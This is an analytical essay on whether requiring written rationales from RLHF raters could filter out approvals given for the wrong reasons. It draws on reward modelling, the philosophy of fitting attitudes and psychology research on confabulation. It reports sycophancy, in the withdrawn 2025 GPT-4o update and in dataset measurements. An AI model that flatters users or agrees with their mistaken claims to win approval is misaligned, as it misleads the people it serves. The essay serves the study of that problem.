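# Asking raters for written reasons in order to screen out approval given for the wrong reasons

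## Ratings, the reasons behind them, and the proposal to ask for those reasons

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human approval. A rater, a person who judges AI answers for training or evaluation, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then use many of these picks to train the chatbot. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as intended only if raters approve of answers because the answers are good. People also approve of things that flatter them, things that match what they already think, and things that someone with power over them wants approved. One proposed remedy is to require raters to write down the reasons for their choices, and then discard or correct the choices whose reasons are bad.

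The remedy depends on a rater's rationale matching the ground of the judgment. The rationale is the reason the rater writes down, and the ground is whatever actually led the rater to the judgment, whether or not the rater says so.

### From a choice to a training signal

*Preference Data*, a chapter by the researcher Nathan Lambert in a textbook on RLHF, explains why companies collect comparisons between answers. Nobody can write a formula that scores answers as people value them, and it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, and an early Anthropic project gave them an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, plus space for notes on the conversation. For training, though, the engineers kept only the record of which answer won, called the preference label. The winning answer may still be incorrect,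 because it only has to be better than the other one.

Engineers next fit a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. They usually assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, set out along with the training steps that follow from it:

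P(raters choose A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one request, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A is ahead by 1, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and if A is ahead by 2, 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). When A is ahead by 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.31, and the adjustment moves the two scores in B's favour.

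The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the chatbot drifts too far from its starting point. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, therefore describes reward models as proxy objectives. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and apply the same formula to the chatbot's own probabilities, but they start from the same labels.

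None of these steps records the rater's reason. If one rater picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks it because it praises the rater's essay, the two labels are identical and affect the chatbot in the same way. Just and colleagues worry about a similar problem that can arise even when raters have legitimate reasons. One rater may prefer a long answer because it is thorough, another a short one because it is concise, and a model trained only on their choices may learn the wrong cue.

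### Reasons of the wrong kind

Moral philosophers have faced a similar difficulty. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) describes a demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him, a case adapted from Roger Crisp, whose demon demands that you prefer a saucer of mud. The threat gives you a strong reason to admire the demon, if you can manage it, but doesn't make him admirable. A wrong-kind reason is one like this, which favours approving of something without bearing on whether it merits approval.

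The distinction matters a great deal to philosophers who define value in terms of approval. They hold that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude, where "fitting" means roughly that the object merits the attitude (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*). If any reason for the attitude counted, a threat could make a saucer of mud valuable by giving people a reason to admire it. These philosophers therefore have to exclude such reasons without appealing to the notion of value they are defining, and they still dispute what makes a reason the wrong kind. The same objection applies to RLHF in practice, because a reward model's scores come from recorded approval and anything that wins approval will tend to raise them.

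An example from Sharadin (2015), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, is closer to paid rating. If a person is generous, that counts in favour of admiring them. An offer of money in return for your admiration counts in favour of it too, but it seems to be the wrong kind of reason. Raters are ordinarily paid for giving a judgment, whichever way it goes, which is harmless, but it would be a problem if their pay depended on the verdict.

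A rater might submit a poem, get one answer full of praise and another pointing out that the second verse does not scan, and pick the praise because it is pleasant to read. Another rater might ask about rent control and pick an answer because it supports their political side. A rater who picks that same answer because they believe it is true has the right kind of reason, even if the belief is mistaken and comes from their politics. When asked to explain their choice, both of the rent control raters might well write "more accurate".

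Reasons involving the employer are even harder to judge. Raters work from long written instructions, so "the guidelines ask for short answers" can be a good reason for a choice, but a guess that the client would like its newest model to win is not. Lambert asks how the workplace of professional raters shapes the data they produce, but leaves the question open and offers no evidence that employers press for particular verdicts.

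Wrong-kind reasons can also count against approval. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote an example from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson about a rich, generous and touchy friend who will give you less if he suspects you of envy. This gives you good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable. Similarly, a rater might mark down a blunt, correct answer for fear of seeming harsh to a supervisor.

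Some influences cause a rater's choice without the rater seeing them as reasons, as when a rater tends to pick whichever answer appears on the left of the screen. Flattery can be a reason or only a cause. One rater may knowingly reward it, while another likes an answer more because of it without noticing.

### How far raters favour agreeable answers

A public failure in 2025 supports this worry. In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and soon withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It explained in a later post that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal was one of several changes that, on the company's early assessment, may together have made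 the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quoted the company as also admitting that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The episode therefore does not show how much the clicks alone contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured preference labels more directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. An AI grader then placed every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

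| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, choosing among four answers | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

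Raters do lean towards agreeable answers, then, but not by much, and in Community Alignment hardly at all. Ties are the commonest result everywhere.

Favouring agreement is not a fault when the user is right. For valid factual claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Much of the overall preference for agreeable answers may therefore be a preference for answers that don't dispute a correct user. Agreement with invalid claims about moral or personal matters is more worrying, and here the datasets differ. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The team also counted how often answers agreed with something they should have challenged. Preferred answers did so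 more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

When two other AI models were used as graders instead, all three overall gaps stayed positive, though the HH-RLHF figure fell to 7.1 with one of them. The graders often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable. Their agreement was between 0.29 and 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction of the overall gaps looks reliable, but the figures for narrow subsets of the data deserve less weight. Three of the researchers had also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best.

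It is unclear why this dataset comes out best. It has more requests about morals and self-image than the other two, and its raters followed a protocol meant to bring out differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who chooses, what examples they see and what the protocol asks them to judge, as well as on the answers themselves. They also summarise earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found by regression on HH-RLHF that raters tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. The newer figures do not overturn that finding, but they suggest that the effect is smaller and less consistent than the phrase "human feedback teaches flattery" implies.

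A more basic limit of counts like these is that they record which answers won but not why raters chose them, so they can't be used to identify which labels to remove. An agreeable answer to a mistaken user may have won because it was better written. A gap near zero may result from some raters rewarding flattery and others punishing it. And if most users in a dataset are right, raters can have good reasons to favor agreement, but the team points out that the data can still teach a model the broader lesson that agreeing with users is rewarded.

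### The proposal and where it came from

A preference label doesn't show why the rater preferred one answer to the other. If the rater also writes down the reason, someone else can judge whether it bears on the answer's merit. If it doesn't, they can drop the label or send the comparison to another rater.

Suppose a hundred raters compare a flattering but mistaken answer A with a blunt but correct answer B, and 60 of them choose A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put A ahead by about 0.41. If 30 of those 60 write that they chose A because it was nicer about their work, and someone reading the reasons discards their labels, 30 choices for A and 40 for B remain. B then leads by about 0.29, and the chatbot's training favors B instead of A. If the same 30 raters had written that A was clearer, the reader would have kept their labels and A would have stayed ahead.

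A reader can recognise a poor reason for a rating without knowing the right answer. For example, "it was kind about my poem" is a poor reason for preferring a critique, whether or not the poem is any good. Checking the answers themselves requires somebody who knows the right answer, so asking for reasons becomes more attractive as chatbots take on work that raters cannot easily check. Screening the reasons can catch individual bad labels, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting whole categories of data, which corrects for a tendency but leaves each bad label in place. Engineers could also use the rationales that survive the screening to train generative reward models, which write an assessment before they give a verdict.

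Researchers were collecting such reasons before chatbots existed. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) describes training a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Such a program usually gets only the review and the correct label, and has to infer which of thousands of words were responsible for the label. The researchers had people highlight the phrases that supported the label. They then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the program to classify each copy less confidently than the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. For three of the four people timed, highlighting phrases and choosing a label took up to about twice as long as choosing a label alone. The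 fourth took more than four times as long.

These results are good, but they don't show what the annotators' judgments were based on. Zaidan and colleagues introduce a rationale as text that "significantly influenced" the annotator's judgment, but they asked annotators to mark words that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. A person can find such words without having been influenced by them. For the learning experiments, one of the researchers marked up all the reviews to fit labels that were already known, so the marks could not have revealed the basis of a fresh judgment. In a smaller trial, where people also chose the labels, two annotators reached opposite verdicts and highlighted some of the same text in support. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

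A year later, Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, modeled the annotator as someone who knows the true weights of the features and highlights phrases accordingly, with some randomness, so that the phrases are evidence about the weights. When Just and colleagues applied rationales to preference labels, they had a language model write them instead of the raters. They gave the model the request, both answers and the recorded choice, and asked it to explain why the winner was better. Training on these explanations matched ordinary training with as little as a third of the data. A rationale can evidently help show what makes answers good while revealing nothing about why a particular rater chose one, and screening requires the rater's own reason.

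## What theory says a written reason can and cannot show

To screen rationales, someone has to decide which reasons are bad, and raters have to write down the bad reasons they have. Philosophers have worked mainly on what makes a reason bad. They also disagree about whether a person can hold an attitude for a wrong-kind reason, and the answer bears on what raters will write.

### What makes a reason the wrong kind

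Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson raised the problem in *Sentiment and Value* (2000). In another paper that year they warned against the "moralistic fallacy", which is to infer that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen read them, an emotion presents its object as having some value, and it fits when the presentation is accurate. Amusement, for example, presents a joke as funny. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions racist and sexist jokes. People may have reasons of fit to be amused by such jokes and moral reasons not to be. The moral reasons are good ones, but they have no bearing on whether the jokes are funny.

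Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this approach is circular because it explains value in terms of fit and then fit in terms of value. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to define value, but less so for a company that already has criteria for a good answer and only wants to know whether its raters applied them.

Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons that come from the object and reasons that come from having the attitude would not screen out every wrong reason for approval. It separates "It is accurate," which is about the answer, from "I get a bonus for picking it," which is about the act of picking. But if a demon punishes people for not admiring him, his threat is a fact about him, and it is still the wrong kind of reason to admire him. Similarly, if an answer praises a rater's poem, that praise is a real feature of the answer. A reader who accepted every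 rationale that named a feature of the answer would therefore accept approval won by flattery.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen therefore try out a stricter condition. A right-kind reason must both justify the attitude and be what the person favours the object for. A woman's courage gives you a reason to admire her and is also what you admire her for. Escaping punishment gives you a reason to want the demon's saucer of mud, but it can't be why you want the mud for its own sake. They suggest that someone who set out to want it that way might try to appreciate its colour, texture or even taste.

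Raters could do something similar. A rater who hopes a particular company's model will win could look for merits in its answer until they found some. They could then sincerely list those merits as reasons, without mentioning why they went looking for them.

Folke Tersman gave a counterexample to the condition. His demon demands that people admire him precisely for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't. That determination both justifies the admiration and is what people admire, yet it is not admirable. D'Arms suggested requiring a right-kind reason for admiration to justify it by being a strength or an achievement, since those are what admiration is concerned with. The demon's threat fails this test because it justifies admiration only by giving people a punishment to avoid. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this repair may work for emotions, but they doubt that it works for desire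 and preference, since people can prefer things for almost any feature. This is a problem for RLHF, which mostly collects preferences, because a rater who explains a preference with "it praised me" may have given an adequate answer.

Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, gets around this by defining a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. For some attitudes, settling the relevant question amounts to having the attitude. If you find the evidence of the butler's guilt convincing, you thereby believe that he did it. Now suppose you will die unless you testify convincingly to his guilt, and you are a terrible liar. You may think this an overwhelming reason to believe him guilty, but finding it convincing only leaves you believing that the belief would be good to have. Hieronymi calls the evidence a constitutive reason for the belief and the threat an extrinsic one. The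 right kind of reasons are constitutive reasons, which are those that bear, or that the person takes to bear, on the question the attitude settles.

The same remark can therefore be a right-kind reason for one rating and a wrong-kind reason for another. "It was kind about my poem" is relevant to which critique the poet enjoyed more, but not to which is more accurate. Screening rationales properly requires first specifying what the raters were supposed to decide.

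Sceptics deny that incentives are reasons for an attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, they hold that the demon's threat is at most a reason to get yourself to desire something, which people confuse with a reason to desire it. Parfit and Allan Gibbard both take this view. Gibbard imagines a courtier of Cleopatra's after she has ordered an unjust execution. It makes sense for the courtier to be angry, and also to want not to be, because anger at the queen is dangerous. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that useful effects give people reasons for actions, and they see no ground for treating attitudes differently. They add that the sceptics would still have to explain, without relying on the notion of value, which considerations are reasons for an attitude and which are only reasons for wanting to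 have it.

*Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason* offers the sceptics a further argument, based on how one reason gives rise to another. For instance, a reason to catch a train is also a reason to leave the house. Supposed wrong-kind reasons give rise to further reasons in a different way, which the paper explains by arguing that they are really reasons to want the attitude and to bring it about. Evidence that the butler is guilty also supports whatever follows from his guilt. A bribe for believing him guilty doesn't support those further beliefs, but it does give you a reason to take a pill that would make you believe he is guilty.

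The dispute has limited bearing on screening, because everyone in it agrees that the threat doesn't make the demon admirable. A reader can discard a label on that basis without deciding whether the threat was "really" a reason. The sceptics' account of how incentives work is more useful. Someone who would gain by approving of an answer has a reason to do whatever leads them to approve, which might include not checking the answer carefully. That rater could then truthfully write, "I found no errors".

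### Clicking and writing are actions

It is hard to admire something because someone is paying you to, as in Sharadin's example, but it is easy to click "approve" for money. Hieronymi's account explains the difference. The distinction between constitutive and extrinsic reasons doesn't apply to ordinary actions such as turning left or preparing dinner, because anything that counts in favour of preparing dinner bears on whether to prepare it. Clicking a button is also an ordinary action, and payment is a normal reason for it. But engineers treat the click as a sign of what the rater thinks of the answer, and a rater can click "approve" without thinking the answer is good.

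Raters who choose ratings for money will also write reasons for money. If a company discards ratings with bad reasons, or stops giving work to the people who submit them, it rewards raters for writing acceptable reasons, whatever actually led to their ratings. Even a rater with no wish to deceive, if paid a fixed sum per comparison, has an incentive to write the shortest reason that will be accepted, and "more accurate and better organised" will be accepted for nearly any comparison.

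Screening should therefore catch more bad reasons for approval among raters who don't know how their written reasons will be used, or who lose nothing by being frank. A pilot study with volunteers who have little at stake may overstate how well screening would work with raters whose income depended on their answers.

### The reason that moved the rater and the reason that would justify the rating

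Even a rater with no incentive to hide anything can write a reason that did not influence their choice. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes motivating reasons as those that a person takes to favour an action and that guide them in acting.

Suppose two answers each give a boiling point for ethanol. Answer A has the right figure and opens by praising the user's question, while B has the wrong figure and no praise. A rater picks A because they enjoy the praise. They then have to give a reason, so they look up the figure and write "A gives the correct boiling point". That reason is true and justifies the label, but it isn't why the rater picked A. If the praise had been in B instead, the same rater would have picked B and perhaps called it clearer.

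Another rater, who already knew the boiling point and ignored the praise, would write the same sentence about A, so nobody could tell the two raters apart by reading their rationales.

Asking raters "Why did you prefer A?" makes them more likely to give a justification they found afterwards. Hieronymi points out that people who ask why someone believes or admires something may be asking for reasons that would support the attitude, not for an account of how it came about. People can keep a belief long after forgetting their reasons for it, and perhaps form one for no reason, and others can still fairly ask them to defend it. So a rater who replies with a justification found afterwards is not necessarily evading the question. A company that wanted to know how the rater came to prefer A would have to ask for that explicitly, and the rater would have to know the answer.

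In the ethanol case the label is correct despite the hidden ground, because A is better. But the same ground can lead to wrong labels in the rater's other comparisons, where the praise may be in the worse answer. The written reason is still useful, since anyone can look up the boiling point and confirm that A deserved to win.

### Four defects and whether a sincere rater could report them

A rater may act on a wrong-kind reason, for instance by choosing an answer because they believe the client wants its newest model to win. Since the rater acted on this reason, they can normally report it, and the main obstacle is that reporting it looks like admitting a fault. A sincere rater might still leave it out if, like the would-be lover of mud, they have found merits in the favoured answer that now seem reason enough to choose it.

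Written reasons reveal even less when the ground for approval is merely a cause, such as an answer's position on the screen. The rater never treated the position as a reason, so it doesn't come to mind when they write their reasons. They could report it only as an observer might, by noticing a run of left-hand choices or having read about the effect, and people who try to identify such causes often get them wrong. Telling raters to be honest does not fix this, because they are not being dishonest.

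Screening by written reasons has its best chance of working when the rater has made a factual mistake. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, believing that to be right. Accuracy is the right kind of reason, but the rater's belief is false. The rater can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, but will readily write "A correctly gives the capital as Sydney", and any reader who knows the capital will catch the error. The rater has to be specific, since "A is more accurate" would hide the error. The reader also has to know the answer or look it up, and much of the appeal of reading reasons was that the reader would not have to.

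Hieronymi also mentions mistakes about whether a consideration bears on the question. A rater might believe that confident answers are more likely to be correct. On Hieronymi's account, confidence is then a bad reason but one of the right kind, because the rater takes it to bear on accuracy. This is not true of a rater who simply enjoys a confident tone. Both might write "A sounds sure of itself", and a reader can at least see that something is wrong without knowing whether A is correct.

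The remaining defect is giving a good reason too much weight, as when a rater rejects the better answer over one misspelled word. Spelling bears on quality, but not enough to decide this case. Clarke and Rawling discuss a parallel difficulty in *True Blame*. Blame should be proportionate to the offence, but they argue that two instances of blame can differ in size without representing the offence any differently, so a theory based only on whether blame represents things truly will miss the difference. Rationales have the same weakness, since "B misspells a word" could come from a rater who gave the misspelling a little weight or from one who based the whole decision on it. A sincere rater can easily name the consideration but may not know how much it counted. Asking what was good about the losing answer would help a little, since a rater who can think of nothing may have stopped at the misspelling.

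### The rater's job decides which reasons disqualify

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what role a rater's judgment should play, and describes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the public.

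Coyne finds all three in published work. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an example of extension, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off in choosing raters. Coyne classes a 2022 Anthropic project as evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Under authority, a judgment counts because of who gives it, not because it is correct. A lone rater lacks that authority, but Coyne thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could act as a kind of "mini-legislature" if the developer consented.

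Coyne does not discuss screening written reasons, but the three roles imply quite different rules for it. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Role | What the rater decides | A reason that counts | A reason that disqualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | "The guidelines ask for short answers" | "I like long answers, whatever the guidelines prefer" |
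| Evidence about a fact | Whether the answer is true | "The dose matches the leaflet" | "This dose suits the client's marketing" |
| Evidence about a community | What people there think | "My neighbours would find this insulting" | "Company policy allows it" |
| Authority | What the system should do | Nearly any honest view of the matter | "My supervisor told me to vote this way" |

When a rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, the rater can have an excellent reason for a label that should still be removed. For example, if the designers want the chatbot to stay out of an argument, a rater who rewards an answer for bravely taking the right side has done the job badly. Coyne holds that designers in this position have no reason not to overrule the rater.

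When ratings are evidence about a community, whether a poor reason should disqualify a rating depends on how the rater supplies that evidence. Some raters may be good judges of what others think, in which case their reasons should be about others. But if the developer has drawn a representative sample, each rater's own reaction is part of what the developer is trying to measure. Suppose two-fifths of the public take offence at a word, many for confused reasons. The confused people are still offended, and if the developer discarded their ratings, the remaining sample would be more thoughtful than the public.

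Screening is most troubling when raters serve as authorities. Coyne argues that overriding raters when they deviate from the designers undermines the independence that gives them authority. Discarding ratings whose written reasons seem unconvincing would have the same effect, much as if officials discarded the ballots of voters whose reasons they thought poor. But Coyne also requires a judgment about harm to be a reasonable view of harmfulness rather than of something else, so a developer could discard a "harmful" label explained by "it was boring", but not one based on a moral view that the designers reject. A bribe would disqualify a rating in any of these roles, because the rating would no longer reliably reflect what the rater thinks.

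Many instructions don't specify which role raters should play. The InstructGPT raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as asking for company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If raters interpret it differently, a reader can't tell whether "most people would like this tone" is a good reason. Coyne recommends splitting the work by topic and choosing a role for each: evidence about facts for a medicine dose, evidence about community views for offensiveness, mainly extension for tone, and authority for political controversy. The case for screening is strongest for the medicine dose, because there is an independent standard and a reader can judge whether a reason is relevant to it.

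### How much screening would remove

Screening can be treated like a medical test. It catches some of the bad cases and raises some false alarms, and its value depends on both rates and on how common the bad cases are. Let b be the share of approvals with bad grounds, d the share of those that the rationales bring to light, and f the share of sound approvals that a reader wrongly flags. After the reader discards everything flagged, the share of bad approvals among those left is

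b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If 200 of 1,000 approvals have bad grounds and a reader wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, screening removes 40 sound approvals and leaves 760, regardless of how often raters with bad grounds disclose them.

| Bad grounds disclosed | Bad approvals removed | Bad approvals left | Bad share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 15.6% |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 9.5% |
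| 90% | 180 | 20 | 2.6% |

With 30% disclosure, the company discards a tenth of its data to cut contamination from 20% to 15.6%. A more careful reader would hardly help, because contamination would still be 14.9% even with no false alarms. Halving contamination to 10% requires disclosure of about 58%.

A rate of 30% isn't especially pessimistic. The rater has to know the ground for their approval, write it down, and word it so that the reader sees the problem. If each step has a two-in-three chance of happening once the earlier ones have, d is just under 30%.

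Screening does nothing when d equals f, and it does harm when f is larger than d. This could happen if honest raters wrote things like "it just felt better" while raters with something to hide wrote polished reasons. If the reader flagged 30% of the sound approvals and only 10% of the bad ones, contamination would rise from 20% to 24.3%.

The overall disclosure rate also hides differences between defects. Suppose that 100 of the 200 bad approvals came from mere causes that raters never report, and the other 100 were disclosed 60% of the time. The overall rate is again 30%, but now even if raters reported everything they knew, 100 bad approvals would remain among 860, or 11.6%. All of these would come from influences that the raters couldn't see. If those influences pushed in the same direction, for instance towards longer answers, a reward model would still learn the bias.

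Judging the proposal therefore requires the false-alarm rate, the share of approvals that are bad, and a separate disclosure rate for each defect, measured with raters who know that someone will act on what they write. If only 50 in 1,000 approvals are bad, the reader with 30% disclosure and 5% false alarms would discard about 48 sound approvals to remove 15 bad ones. Even a good estimate of the share of bad approvals from ordinary ratings might not hold when reasons are required, because raters who know that they must explain themselves may judge more carefully, or may pick whichever answer is easier to defend.

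## Experiments that hide the real cause of a judgment

To measure how often people disclose the real cause of a judgment, a researcher has to know the cause independently of what people say. Psychologists do this by introducing the cause themselves. They prepare two versions of the same material that differ in one feature, randomly assign each person to see one version, and compare the judgments. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the feature made the difference. The psychologists also ask people why they judged as they did, and check whether anyone mentions the feature.

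Such an experiment can show what influenced a group's decisions, but not which members were influenced. Suppose 100 people read a job application with a man's name and 70 recommend hiring him, while another 100 read the same application with a woman's name and 50 recommend hiring her. The man's name probably changed the decisions of at least 20 or so of the first 70. If all 70 cite the applicant's experience as their reason, about 20 have left out a deciding factor, and the other 50 may have told the truth.

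### Identical stockings

The best-known experiment of this kind was partly an accident. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe trying and failing to vary the smell of some clothes, but noticing that the clothes' position on the table mattered a good deal. Posing as consumer researchers, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

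Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When the interviewers then asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of why you made a judgment or choice. The word comes from neurology, where it describes patients with memory disorders who report events that never happened and believe they did. The shoppers had no memory problems, but when asked about their choice, they answered by talking about the stockings in front of them.

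In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. One pair was "ocean–moon", and the researchers expected it to make people think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They wrote that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

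A third experiment more closely resembles what might happen when a rater reads a flattering answer. Students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in the cold group said these features had made them dislike him. In fact they disliked him for his manner, and that made them dislike the features too. A rater who likes an answer because it praises their essay could, for the same reason, find it clearer and better organised, and then sincerely write "clearer and better organised".

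People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's filthy crib. Cutting it had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In a similar experiment, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a documentary. The noise didn't lower their ratings of the film, though 55% said it had.

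These false positives matter for screening because a rater can report a bad reason that didn't affect the judgment. A company might try to raise disclosure by asking directly, "Did the tone of the answer influence you?" The detergent experiment suggests that the answers would be unreliable. When the researchers asked the students that sort of question, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who reported an influence with their estimate of the number actually influenced. The reported number was zero for some words and 244% of the estimate for one. If raters answered the same way, the company would discard sound labels from raters who wrongly reported an influence and keep bad labels from raters who didn't notice one.

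### Whether people know more than outsiders about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly make someone judge that way and report that, without looking inward. Someone who enjoyed a party says "I liked the people" after considering why people in general enjoy parties and checking that nobody they strongly disliked was there.

If so, an outsider who hears only a description of the situation should give the same explanations as the people who were in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader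 expected to meet her. Readers judged her on four qualities and then said how much each of the five things had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such things would affect their own judgments.

| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
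| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports of what had influenced them closely resembled the guesses of people who had read nothing. On intelligence, the readers were very accurate, but the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other qualities, the readers' reports bore almost no relation to the actual influences.

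Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's, which is a demanding test for written rationales. They expect people such as admissions officers and car mechanics to explain themselves well, because their professions teach explicit rules and correct those who depart from them. Raters with long guidelines and regular feedback may be in the same position. If so, anyone who had read the guidelines and the two answers could have written the rationale, and a company that collects it learns little about the particular rater.

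They also list influences that people should be especially bad at reporting, including the order in which things appear, their position, and their contrast with whatever came just before, because none of these seems like a reason to think well or badly of anything. Raters who work through hundreds of comparisons encounter all of them. People are also bad at noticing when the absence of something has affected them. A rater might dislike an answer because it lacked the usual friendly opening, and never think to mention that.

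### Objections to the stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And a hidden influence can change a judgment without being its main cause, so participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

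Smith and Miller (1978) made the more basic complaint that nothing could prove the theory wrong. Nisbett and Wilson take inaccurate reports as evidence that people can't observe their own thinking, and explain accurate ones by saying that people's theories about themselves happened to be right. This complaint isn't quite fair, since reports that beat outsiders' guesses would count against Nisbett and Wilson. But Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job applicant data, argued that the original statistical tests were the wrong ones, and found clear evidence that readers did have some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table are between group averages. If grades mattered a lot to one reader and little to another, and both reported this correctly, averaging would hide their self-knowledge.

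Peter White went further in 1980, in a paper whose title called it a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson. White proposed, among other things, that people explain their judgments more accurately when they remember more of what happened while they were judging. That would have helped rating projects, which can ask for a reason within seconds. However, *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of White's data and a new experiment with 51 students, and neither supported the idea. In a review of the debate's first ten years, White argued that clear tests of people's access to their own thinking are hard to devise. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) cites that review when describing the debate as having come to a standstill.

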